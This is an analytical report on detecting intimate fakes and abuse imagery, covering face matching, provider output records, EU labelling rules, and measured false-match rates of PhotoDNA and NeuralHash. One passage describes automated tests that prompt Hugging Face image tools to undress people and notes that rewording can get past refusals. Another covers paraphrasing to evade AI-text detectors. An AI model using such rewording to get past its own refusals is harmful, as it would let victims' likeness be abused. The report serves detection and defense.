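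Nobody has settled how alike two faces must be to count as the same person. Mai and colleagues found no legal guidance on how similar the faces must be, which features count, or whether software results must agree with a human investigator's judgement. They describe a study that compared synthetic faces from six face generators with the real faces in the training data. The similarity threshold produced matches in every dataset, but some of the matched pictures had no visible face, and reviewers disagreed about whether others looked alike.

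Face swaps and nudified photographs are easier in this respect because they contain the victim's real likeness. Pictures generated from scratch are less certain because they may resemble a real woman by chance. Software can also miss a victim whose face is outside the frame. Forensic scientists can identify people from tattoos, skin marks or the veins in their hands, but Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone has studied these features in synthetic images.

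### Consent after the match

Face search can find a person but can't show whether she agreed to appear. YouTube considers consent only after a match. According to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026), an uploader can contest a claim on the grounds that the person gave explicit consent, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it wasn't altered with AI, or that the person doesn't appear in it. YouTube hasn't said how long it takes to review a dispute, whether a human always reviews it, or how many disputes succeed.

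For intimate images, it makes sense to ask the enrolled person first, because she knows whether she consented. An adult performer could approve her own videos and object to the fakes. But the enrolled person would have to look at each match to decide, and some would be pictures of her abuse. YouTube also tells uploaders who filed the claim against them. If a pornography site did the same, an abuser would learn that his victim had found the picture.

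YouTube doesn't allow pornography, so its system has been tested mostly on impersonation. For the same protection against intimate fakes, a woman would have to enrol with each site that might host them, giving her face and ID to the companies she has least reason to trust. A charity such as SWGfL could check her identity once and pass on only the face template. But a template is much more revealing than a StopNCII hash because it identifies her in any picture rather than just one, and she can't change her face if the template leaks.

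### The same face going in and coming out

Image tools can compare faces without enrolling anyone in a database. The check proposed by Bouchaud and Faddoul of AI Forensics, described earlier, looks for sexual results that show the same face as the picture the user supplied. Face-recognition software such as ArcFace can compare the faces, and a program such as NudeNet can detect exposed body parts. The software can delete both pictures right after the check.

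A host can run the same check from outside by sending each tool a test picture with an instruction to undress the person in it. After AI Forensics' first study, some people objected that Hugging Face couldn't moderate its Spaces this way because each one runs its owner's code. Bouchaud and Faddoul reply that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use the Gradio framework, which lets other programs operate almost any tool built with it. They built an automated system to run these tests, and by August 2026 it had found several Spaces that could undress a person in any picture.

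They didn't report how many such Spaces the system missed or wrongly flagged. They call the face-similarity threshold arbitrary and describe the method as a first filter. A missed detection matters less when testing a tool than when judging a single picture, because the tester can try again. If the check recognised only half of all successful undressings, and the attempts were independent, a tool that complied ten times would go undetected about once in a thousand tests. But a tool that refuses ten times may still comply if the request is worded differently.

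### What the provider remembers

A provider of an AI tool could also keep a hash or embedding of everything the tool produces and check pictures against these records when platforms ask. A match would show where a picture came from even if no one had reported it.

Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested this idea on text. In their system, the provider stores every answer its language model gives. When someone submits a passage, the software finds the most similar stored answer and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. They measured similarity with a neural embedding of meaning and with BM25, an older search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

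They collected answers of about 300 tokens (word fragments) from three language models and rewrote them with DIPPER, a paraphrasing program they had built. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written answers. The table shows the percentage of the most heavily rewritten answers that each detector caught.

| Detector | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, shared words | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
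| Stored answers, embedding of meaning | 87.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Watermark | 55.8 | 51.4 | Not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 32.7 | 21.6 | 38.1 |

When the store held all three models' answers to the same questions, the embedding's detection rate for GPT2-XL fell to 75.4%, while the older formula, which compares shared words, detected 95.2%. Answers to one question mean nearly the same thing but are worded differently, so the embedding confuses them more easily, much as similar photographs cause trouble.

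The results held up fairly well at larger scale. As the store grew from one million to 15 million passages, detection by shared words fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book-style passages and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style passages. Detection fell below 25% for passages of 20 tokens. The researchers estimated that storing all of ChatGPT's answers at its 2023 traffic would take five terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard drive.

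A determined user can rewrite a text repeatedly. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can cut the accuracy of such systems by 75%, though they may also have destroyed some of the original meaning. The 1% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a platform. A teacher checking 30 essays would rarely see a false alarm, but a platform checking ten million harmless uploads would see 100,000.

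For images, a provider could combine its records with an invisible watermark, a signal hidden in the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both methods on the same copies, and at least one method succeeded for 69% of the image copies. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint, an international standard, beyond its match threshold for 62% of images, so the provider should calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

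A provider whose software can recognise an abusive intimate image should refuse to produce it, so records of a generator's outputs help mostly with fakes that got past the safeguards. These records could also help the police if the provider links each output to an account. But a match shows only that the tool made the picture, not whether the person depicted consented.

### What the EU code asks for

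The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Independent experts in working groups chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can follow to show that they comply. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

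For pictures, the code generally calls for digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of outputs, but doing only that doesn't meet their duty. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft had required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary".

A company that does keep such records must limit them to outputs, secure them and delete them once they have served their purpose. It must let users see its logging policy and control what it logs, who has access and how long it keeps the data. Under the code, none of this creates a general commitment to log or monitor users' prompts.

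These rules protect people who use an image tool for private but harmless purposes. They also make the record less useful against abuse, because abusers have the most reason to turn logging off. Krishna and colleagues anticipated this conflict in 2023 and argued that detecting AI-generated text was a good enough reason to temporarily override deletion requests. The code favours the user more, which is reasonable for a rule about labelling AI content in general. A law aimed at intimate images could favour the user less, for instance by requiring providers to keep fingerprints of sexual outputs for a few months.

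Anyone who can query even a well-run record can test whether a particular text or picture came from the tool, and so learn what other people made. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users, restricting the number of queries and answering only yes or no. For intimate images, the trusted users could be platforms and victim-support services. Storing fingerprints is also safer than storing the pictures, because an archive of intimate fakes would attract thieves.

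### What the methods leave out

| Method | What somebody stores | What it finds | What it misses | Who bears the privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by resemblance | Embeddings of reported pictures, or of a victim's ordinary photographs | Heavily edited copies and some new fakes made from a stored photograph | Fakes that resemble nothing stored | People whose lawful pictures look similar and go to a moderator |
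| Face search | A template of each enrolled person's face | New fakes and unreported recordings that show the face | People who haven't enrolled, and pictures without a visible face | The enrolled person, and everyone whose face the software scans |
| Output records | A hash or embedding of each output | Pictures made with the provider's own tool, including altered copies | Output from other tools, and anything the provider didn't log | Everyone who uses the tool |

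Output records have the largest gap, because they cover only providers that choose to keep them. A nudify service earns money by making these fakes and has no reason to help trace them. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that such sites attract more than 40 million unique visitors a month. There is no central record of what people make with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can ask for contact details before the download but can't see what people then make on their own machines. Mai and colleagues also cite a study that found 35,000 add-on files on public sites that could adapt a model to make non-consensual images of particular people. Watermarks don't reliably fill this gap, because findings conflict on whether they survive when someone retrains a model.

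A fake from an offline model may therefore reach a platform with no record of its origin and no related image on any list. Face search is the only one of these methods that could still link it to the victim when someone first posts it, and only if she has enrolled. Her face template would also have to be on the platform's server, where the uploads are. Otherwise, platforms would have to send the faces in every upload to whoever holds the templates, which would avoid sharing victims' templates with platforms but would share the face data of everyone else who appears in an upload.

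## How often matching errs on ordinary images

Defenders of matching often respond to worries about false accusations by citing one of two error rates. Microsoft's PhotoDNA supposedly makes a false match about once in 50 billion. Apple said its scan of iCloud Photos would have less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging any given account. Both claims concern ordinary, undoctored pictures, and for years outsiders had little to check them against.

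### Where the two numbers came from

The European Commission gave the PhotoDNA figure to the European Parliament in 2023 and described it as "based on testing". *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) traces the figure to Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. Farid's written testimony to a US House committee, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), gives PhotoDNA an "expected error rate" of about 1 in 50 billion without an explanation of how he arrived at it.

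In 2008, before the software existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set requirements for any technology that would search for CSAM. It had to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and recognise at least 99% of abuse images. It also had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, without extracting or sharing anything that identified what the picture showed. By 2019 the one-in-50-billion target was being described as an expected error rate, and by 2023 as a test result. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, knew of no rigorous independent test that confirmed it, though someone may have run one.

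When an interviewer on SafeToNet Foundation's podcast *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021) called the requirements "set up to fail", Farid agreed and said any one of them would have been impossible even with current technology. He seems to have been talking about software that recognises any abuse image, the problem companies were stuck on before PhotoDNA narrowed the task to known images.

Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions an NCMEC study that put the false match rate even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion, and missed matches below 2%. He reasonably suspects that the study mixed measurement with mathematical assumptions. Even at the higher rate of 1 in 50 billion, a tester would have to check 50 billion innocent images to expect one false match, as many as people uploaded to Facebook in 50 days in 2019.

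Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure for wrongly flagging an account was openly a calculation. Apple chose its threshold of 30 matches to reach that figure, starting from a test in which 100 million photos produced 3 false matches. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls this a fairly reasonable procedure as long as nobody is attacking the system. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* criticizes the test because Apple didn't disclose what the photos showed or the size of the hash list, which directly affects the result. The sample also wasn't large, since WhatsApp users were already sharing 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017.

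### Per comparison, per image, per account

An error rate for matching can mean three things. The rate per comparison is the chance that two unrelated pictures match. The rate per image is the chance that an innocent upload matches anything on the list. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* defines this rate for a given threshold and database, because it changes with both. When it is small, it is roughly the rate per comparison multiplied by the number of hashes on the list. The rate per account is the chance that a person's whole collection produces enough false matches to trigger action, so it also depends on how many pictures they have and how many matches the operator requires.

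Much of the dispute over PhotoDNA is about whether the 1 in 50 billion figure for false matches applies to each image or to each comparison of an image with a hash. If a system checks a billion uploads a day against ten million hashes, a per-image rate would mean one false match every 50 days, while a per-comparison rate would mean 200,000 a day.

Farid evidently meant errors per image. The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying an image, and in his testimony Farid compared PhotoDNA's figure with the 91% accuracy of a Facebook classifier that distinguished broccoli from marijuana. He concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to compete, which is about right if both figures are error rates per image.

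### 202,599 celebrity faces

In work first posted in November 2024, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied how PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash behave on unaltered photographs, which did not require knowing how either function works internally. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran PhotoDNA from leaked code, since Microsoft has never published the algorithm.

Their main collection was CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They chose faces because these are common both in abuse images and in the photos on people's phones. They also made four blurred versions of the set, three with the whole picture blurred to different degrees and one with only the face blurred, since offenders sometimes blur their faces to hide their identity. For comparison, they hashed the same number of pictures from PASS, a collection of images without people.

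They then counted false matches between visibly different pictures. If they couldn't decide whether two matching pictures were different, they didn't count the match as false. To count missed matches, they identified at least 4,629 pictures in CelebA that duplicated or closely resembled another one, and checked how many of these the hash had matched.

NeuralHash counted two pictures as a match only if all 96 bits of their hashes agreed. PhotoDNA needs a threshold for how far apart two hashes can be. Each hash consists of 144 numbers between 0 and 255, and the distance between two hashes is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If every number differed by 12.5, the distance would be 150. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used thresholds of 150 and 175, which Steinebach had suggested as a good compromise.

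| Hash function and pictures | False matches | Pictures involved | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either function, pictures without people | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 12 | 24 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, light blur | 12 | 25 | 65.9% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 6 | 12 | 77.3% |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 126 | 260 | 57.9% |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 270 | 588 | 47.3% |
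| PhotoDNA at 150, unblurred faces | 1 | 2 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA at 175, unblurred faces | 32 | 64 | 17.8% |

The published miss rates for NeuralHash are a point or two lower than the researchers' counts imply, though the difference doesn't matter much here. They list 1,559 correct matches for unblurred faces, which out of 4,629 would be a miss rate of 66.3%.

NeuralHash's false matches are the more surprising result, because a 96-bit hash should hardly ever produce one. If the bits were random and independent, the first match would be expected after about 280 trillion images, but with images of faces it came after about 70,000.

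Part of the reason is that some bits hardly vary from one face to the next. On pictures without people, each of the 96 bits was a 1 in 35% to 65% of cases, but on unblurred faces, 30 bits fell outside that range. This bias alone would still put the first coincidence at around 12 trillion pictures, so most of the shortfall must come from correlations between bits. On the faces, about 14% of pairs of bits agreed noticeably more or less often than chance would predict, compared with 0.2% on pictures without people. Portraits have a head in the middle and a background around it, so the network has fewer ways to tell them apart than the length of its hash suggests.

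Blurring the whole picture removes still more of the differences. In the heavily blurred set, two hashes were each shared by five different photographs.

Before publishing, the researchers sent their findings to both companies. By their account, Apple reproduced every result, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking into solutions. Their talks with Microsoft were constructive and still under way, and the researchers say the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. Apple had dropped its scan by then, but NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. Apple replaced the macOS version of NeuralHash around the end of 2023. The newer version produced the same 12 false matches on unblurred faces, and 90, up from 6, on images where only the face was blurred.

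### One pair in 20 billion

To compare the two functions, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated how long an ideal random hash would have to be to produce false matches as often as each function did. PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits, but at a threshold of 150 it produced false matches as often as an ideal hash of 34.2 bits, or about once in 20 billion (2³⁴·²) comparisons.

A simple count gives the same result. Without the known duplicates, 197,970 photographs remained. They form 19.6 billion pairs, and one of those pairs matched wrongly. PhotoDNA's false match rate per comparison on celebrity faces, at the stricter threshold, was therefore about two and a half times the official 1 in 50 billion, which is close agreement for such a rare event.

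False matches become alarmingly likely as the list grows. The table, calculated from the study's effective lengths, shows the chance that an innocent face picture would be falsely matched if the list also consisted of faces like these.

| Function and threshold | Comparisons per false match | Innocent faces matched, list of 1 million | Innocent faces matched, list of 10 million | False matches per billion faces, list of 10 million |
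|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA at 150 | 20 billion | 0.005% | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| PhotoDNA at 175 | 600 million | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16 million |
| NeuralHash, exact match | 1.7 billion | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6 million |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the functions miss the 1-in-50-billion requirement by many orders of magnitude. PhotoDNA's false-match rate of 0.05% per image, checked against a list of ten million, is about 25 million times the requirement. Its rate per comparison with a single listed image is 2.5 times the requirement. Both figures come from the same single pair of photographs.

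One false match in 19.6 billion pairs gives a very uncertain rate. The usual 95% interval runs from 1 in 3.5 billion to 1 in 770 billion, and the official figure, read as a rate per comparison, is well within it. The difference between one false match among faces and none among pictures without people could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that PhotoDNA does worse on faces at this threshold. The evidence of worse performance on faces is much stronger at a threshold of 175, where the counts are 32 and zero, and for NeuralHash, where they are 12 and zero.

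If the official figure is read as a rate per image, however, it is too low even at the favorable end of the interval. At 1 false match in 770 billion comparisons, a list of ten million faces would still wrongly match one unlisted face in 77,000. For a true rate of 1 in 50 billion images with that list, two unrelated pictures would have to match less than once in 500 quadrillion comparisons, and a test with 20 billion pairs is far too small to measure that.

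For intimate images, the choice between thresholds of 150 and 175 would greatly affect the number of false matches. Suppose a platform checks ten million face pictures a week against a PhotoDNA list of two million hashes, about the size of StopNCII's, and 1,000 of the uploads are copies of listed images. At 150, it would find about 760 copies and make about 1,000 false matches. At 175, it would find about 820 copies and make nearly 33,000 false matches, so it would need some 32,000 extra reviews to find 60 more copies.

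### Thirty matches in one account

Apple's 30-match rule was meant to tolerate errors of this kind, and it works well within limits. For unblurred faces, the study found about 570 false matches per million photos when matching against a list of one million. The table shows the chance of reaching 30 matches by accident if each photo is an independent draw.

| Face photos in the account | False matches to expect | Chance of 30 or more |
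|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.7 | About 1 in a trillion |
| 20,000 | 11.5 | About 4 in a million |
| 30,000 | 17.2 | About 3 in a thousand |

With 10,000 face photos, an account's chance of being flagged by accident is roughly at the limit Apple promised, even though the error rate is some 570 times the 1 in a million that Apple had assumed as a worst case. Doubling the number of photos makes an accidental flag about four million times likelier, though still unlikely, because the expected number of false matches moves closer to the 30 needed for a flag.

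But photos in a library aren't independent, because people keep near-identical shots of one scene and photograph the same few faces for years. If the 10,000 photos were 2,000 groups of five near-identical shots, and all five matched whenever one did, six falsely matching groups would be enough to trigger a flag. The chance of a false flag would rise from 1 in a trillion to about 1 in 800.

That case is extreme, because NeuralHash gave different hashes to about two-thirds of the near-copies in the celebrity set, so a group of five would usually match only in part. This unreliability would have protected some innocent users, but it would also have protected offenders.

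The list can also make false matches dependent on one another. If many different faces share one hash, as in the blurred sets, and a listed image has that hash, it will produce false matches in many photos and accounts at once. The calculation for separate photos doesn't account for this.

An accidental flag would not have led straight to an accusation, because Apple planned to check the matched pictures against a second hash and then show them to reviewers. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that such steps can reduce the effective error rate substantially, but they didn't test the whole system. They found that Apple's margin of safety at the first stage depends heavily on what people photograph.

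### Portraits on both sides

All of these projections assume that innocent pictures resemble each other, and the listed images, as closely as CelebA photographs resemble one another. Most CelebA photographs are frontal shots of celebrities with little background, and more than 70% of the people are white. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that the set is narrow and call it a starting point. They asked organisations that hold CSAM for a way to test on real material, but had received no positive answer when they submitted the paper.

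A false match needs two similar pictures, one from a user and one on the list. The researchers compared portraits with portraits, which makes such similarity more likely than comparing family snapshots with a list of abuse images. Apple's own test suggests the difference is large. At the study's rate, checking 100 million portraits against a million listed portraits would give about 57,000 false matches. Apple found 3 in its test. Its photos surely weren't all portraits, and the size of its list is unknown, but if even one photo in a hundred had been as likely to match as a CelebA portrait, a list of a million would have produced about 570 false matches.

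So the study probably overstates how often NeuralHash would have erred on iCloud. It is a better model for a pornography site that checks uploads against a list of intimate images, because both the uploads and the listed images are nude or sexual pictures of adults in a limited range of poses. The closest published test is Apple's second one, which compared about 500,000 adult pornographic images with the list of CSAM hashes and found no false matches. That result only rules out rates above roughly 6 in a million, and the listed images showed children, not adults. Nobody in this dispute seems to have tested lawful adult pictures against a list of adult intimate images, though sites will make that comparison every day under Ofcom's measure.

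### What counts as a missed copy

The miss rates also need careful reading, because not all the pairs that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expected to match were copies. Some were identical files or the same picture with a different filter, but others were separate photographs of a person in a very close pose. A platform might be glad to catch those too, but a system that looks for copies of a listed image hasn't failed when it misses a different photograph. The paper doesn't break the 4,629 pairs down by kind, so we can't tell how much of PhotoDNA's 24% miss rate comes from real copies.

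Steinebach's tests suggest that PhotoDNA misses only a small share of copies after the most common changes. He altered 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders, chosen because the poses are so alike, and measured how much each copy's hash differed from the original's. PhotoDNA recognised about 98.7% of the compressed or resized copies at a threshold of 150 and about 99.5% at 175, which fits the 99% requirement fairly well. It did much worse on cropped copies. When he removed nine rows and nine columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long, PhotoDNA recognised 16% of them at 150 and 56% at 175. The high miss rate in the celebrity set and the low one in Steinebach's can therefore both be right, because the two sets contain different kinds of copies.

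Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only exact NeuralHash matches, and say that Apple's documents also allow for close ones, which would lower the miss rate. But Abelson and colleagues state that NeuralHash needs two equal fingerprints, and *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) also reports that Apple's system looked for exact matches. On that reading, the high miss rate applies to the design as Apple published it, at least for the kinds of pairs that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted. Allowing close matches would also have produced more false matches. In the 2022 paper, a tolerance of about a tenth of the bits already made 1% of harmless images match.

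### Thresholds nobody has published

Microsoft has not disclosed which distance or threshold it uses, so 150 and 175 are outsiders' estimates. Steinebach recommended them after finding no false matches at either threshold. His study and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's conflict less than the later paper suggests when it presents its results as contradicting his. In his larger test, he compared 600 random pictures with a collection of 160,000, making 96 million comparisons. At the rates Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found, that test would produce an average of about 0.005 false matches at 150 and 0.16 at 175, so finding none was the most likely outcome at both thresholds.

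Steinebach also warned that a service with billions of images a day and a much larger list might need a lower threshold than the one he proposed. A lower threshold would produce fewer false matches than the celebrity study projects but miss more altered copies. He also noticed the effect of related photographs. Apart from a colour picture and its black-and-white version, the closest pair in his large collection, at a distance of 221, seemed to come from one series taken within a short time. The next closest were photos of giraffes in one scene with their heads in different positions.

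The closest thing to a field measurement is Microsoft's report to the EU on its messaging services for 2024. Microsoft scanned more than 9.6 billion images and videos worldwide with PhotoDNA and MD5, a cryptographic hash, and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material. It later reversed its decision on 22 of them, which is about one for every 440 million items scanned and under 0.1% of the items identified.

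This supports the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's claim that the predicted flood of errors never came, at least as far as users could see. It doesn't measure the hash's own error rate, because Microsoft combines matching with manual review, and its analysts keep bad entries off its list by checking the images behind the hashes that outside organisations supply. The report doesn't give the number of matches that reviewers rejected. If 0.05% of the 9.6 billion items had matched falsely, reviewers would have had to reject 4.8 million pictures to find 26,000. That seems unlikely, but the published figures can't rule it out.

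Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider their estimates in line with the 0.12% false-match rate that Meta reported after appeals. But Meta's rate depends on which users appeal, while theirs is the share of all innocent pictures that match something. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) covers deliberately altered images and gives no new rate for ordinary ones. Microsoft could settle most of the question by publishing its threshold, the size of its list and the number of matches its reviewers reject.

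## What happens after a wrong match

Suppose a man sends his sister a photograph of his children on a beach, in a chat that is not end-to-end encrypted. The photograph's hash happens to fall within the matching threshold of a listed abuse image's hash. The service deletes the photograph and suspends his account, and the notice he receives may not tell him which picture caused it.

American law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University explains in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* that platforms send many of these reports without human review, typically when a hash matches confirmed abuse imagery. One platform employee told her research team that "all companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something."

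NCMEC forwards the report to the police in the man's country. An officer opens the file, sees a beach and closes the case, but can't restore the man's account. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that reviews and appeals can take a long time, and that people may meanwhile suffer damage to their reputation and lose access to their personal data. The reporting duty covers only child abuse material, so an uploader wrongly matched to a list of adult intimate images normally loses a post or an account but doesn't end up with a police file.

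A bad hash match is only one way a person can be wrongly accused. The hash may match correctly, but to a picture that never belonged on the list. A classifier may misjudge a new picture that is on no list. Or the match may be correct, but the picture is lawful where the accused person lives, or somebody else sent it from their account. Companies and police forces seldom count these cases separately, so their published figures are easy to misread.

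### Rare images and common mistakes

The share of flags that are wrong depends on the software's error rate and on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are of the kind sought. On messaging services the base rate is tiny. Microsoft's scans in 2024 found about 2.7 abusive items per million. LinkedIn found one among some 24 million images and videos from the EU that year, according to the European Commission's latest evaluation of voluntary scanning, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

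Suppose a service carries a billion pictures, and 2,700 of them are copies of listed abuse images. Its software finds 90% of the copies, or 2,430, and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. That produces about a million wrong flags, so more than 99% of all flags are wrong.

Precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of innocent pictures that the software flags. Most flags are right only if *f* is smaller than *pr*, which here means fewer than about one wrong flag per 400,000 innocent pictures.

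A second check, such as a different hash or a human reviewer, can greatly change the result. The table assumes that this check keeps 95% of the real copies. It lets through one wrong flag in 1,000 if its mistakes are independent of the first check's, but one in ten if it tends to make the same mistakes.

| System | Real copies flagged | Innocent pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
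| Wrong on 1 innocent picture in 1,000 | 2,430 | 1,000,000 | 0.24% |
| The same, with an independent second check | 2,309 | 1,000 | 70% |
| The same, with a second check that makes similar mistakes | 2,309 | 100,000 | 2.3% |
| Wrong on 1 innocent picture in a million | 2,430 | 1,000 | 71% |
| The same, with an independent second check | 2,309 | 1 | 99.96% |

Two hashes that both record an image's layout may confuse the same two portraits, so adding the second helps less than its own error rate suggests. A person judges pictures differently and is usually a much better second check. But if the first check performed as in the top row, a reviewer would have to look at about 400 innocent pictures for each abusive one.

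Wilde (2026) points out in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that the base rate also depends on whose pictures the software searches. If police search a suspect's phone on which one picture in 100 is abusive, about 90% of the matches from the software in the top row are correct. This is a practical reason, apart from privacy, to limit searches to suspects.

The European Commission confuses precision with the false positive rate. It repeats a claim by Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". In the top row of the table, a 0.1% false positive rate gives a precision of only 0.24%. Both of Thorn's figures could be correct for a test collection containing many abuse images, but precision would be far lower on ordinary messages.

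### What the companies count

Companies that scan private messages in the EU must report their errors to the Commission each year. They use different definitions, and none gave separate figures for each technology it uses.

| Company | What the error figure measures | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, hash matching | Flagged items that human reviewers didn't confirm as CSAM | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
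| Meta, hash matching | Removed items that Meta restored after appeals | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
| Yubo, a social app, classifiers | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

The 0.12% that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite is what Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) calls an overturn rate. It covers unencrypted Messenger and Instagram Direct threads that included an EU user. It can't show how often innocent pictures match, because Meta didn't publish the number of pictures it scanned.

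Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million removals, roughly 5%, and won 2.3% of those appeals, or about 1,800. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, Meta made about 35,000 mistakes in total. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they are innocent have the strongest reason to appeal. If Meta decides appeals correctly, the share of wrong removals is probably between 0.12% and 2.3%.

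Google's figure is a better measure of matching because it comes from reviewers instead of users. Ten errors is a small count, but about 99.5% of the flags were right. By the formula above, Google's software must wrongly flag innocent pictures far less often than abusive ones appear. Yubo's much higher figure covers new material and grooming, which no hash list can find.

Careful matching doesn't prevent every wrong suspension. Google reinstated 19 of the 216 accounts whose owners appealed in 2024, but the Commission doesn't give the reasons. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body, but platforms often don't supply the material it needs to review the case. According to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 disputes about suspensions of all kinds and got enough material to fully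 review fewer than 150. It decided more than 7,300 in the user's favour by default because the platform hadn't supplied the material within 30 days.

The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether voluntary scanning is proportionate, but added that there were "no indications" that it isn't. With data this incomplete, the lack of such indications is only weak evidence that scanning is proportionate. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) and *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* report that the legal basis for scanning lapsed in April 2026 and that the EU restored it in July until 3 April 2028.

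### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police, showing three officers with batons beating a person on the ground. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta removed the post 16 months later because the cartoon matched an image in its matching bank for criminal organisations. The post had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it.

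A human reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to the bank, and the software correctly identified the post as a copy. Meta's procedure for such banks requires two reviewers to agree, which should catch most mistakes. If each reviewer misjudges one image in 100, and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same image only once in 10,000. But two people who see police insignia and a beating can easily misread the cartoon in the same way.

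Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. The Colombian user's appeal failed because Meta decided that the post broke a different rule, on violence and incitement. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. The appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had removed the cartoon. Meta acted only after the Board chose the case, and then restored the other posts and reversed the penalties on users' accounts.

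Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but barred it from publishing the number. If people had appealed at the same rate as in Meta's 2024 message figures, 215 appeals would correspond to about 4,300 removals. That is a rough guess, since people may be more likely to appeal the removal of a political cartoon than of other posts.

A service's average error rate can hide a case like this, in which one bad entry is wrong nearly every time it matches. Counting successful appeals separately for each listed hash would expose it quickly. The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries with many successful appeals, limit how long a flagged entry can stay in a bank, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that some teams were building ways to flag such entries for another review, and that it was testing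 a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals.

### The father's photographs

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father who had photographed his naked toddler for a doctor. Google flagged the photographs and reported him. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite her article when discussing hash matching, as an example of the severe consequences of being falsely flagged. However, the photographs were flagged by a classifier rather than by hash matching, since they were new and not on any hash list.

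A longer hash or a stricter matching threshold would therefore not have helped him. Human review is also a weaker safeguard in such cases. When a hash wrongly matches a beach photograph to a listed abuse image, a moderator can see the mistake at once. But a medical photograph may really show a naked child, and the moderator may not be able to tell from the picture that it was taken for an innocent reason.

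Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, describes classifiers that cybercrime prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested on seized material. The classifiers flagged 5% to 7% of the harmless items, including flowers and a baby in a nappy. The prosecutors had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for evidence already seized from a suspect. At a 6% error rate, scanning a billion ordinary pictures would produce 60 million wrong flags.

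Wilde argues that nobody can establish error rates for new material in advance, because that would require a representative sample of images that no one has found. This is a strong objection to claims about how much a classifier catches, but a weaker one to claims about how often it flags images wrongly, since reviewers can check what it flagged, as Yubo's moderators do.

### Reports that are not crimes

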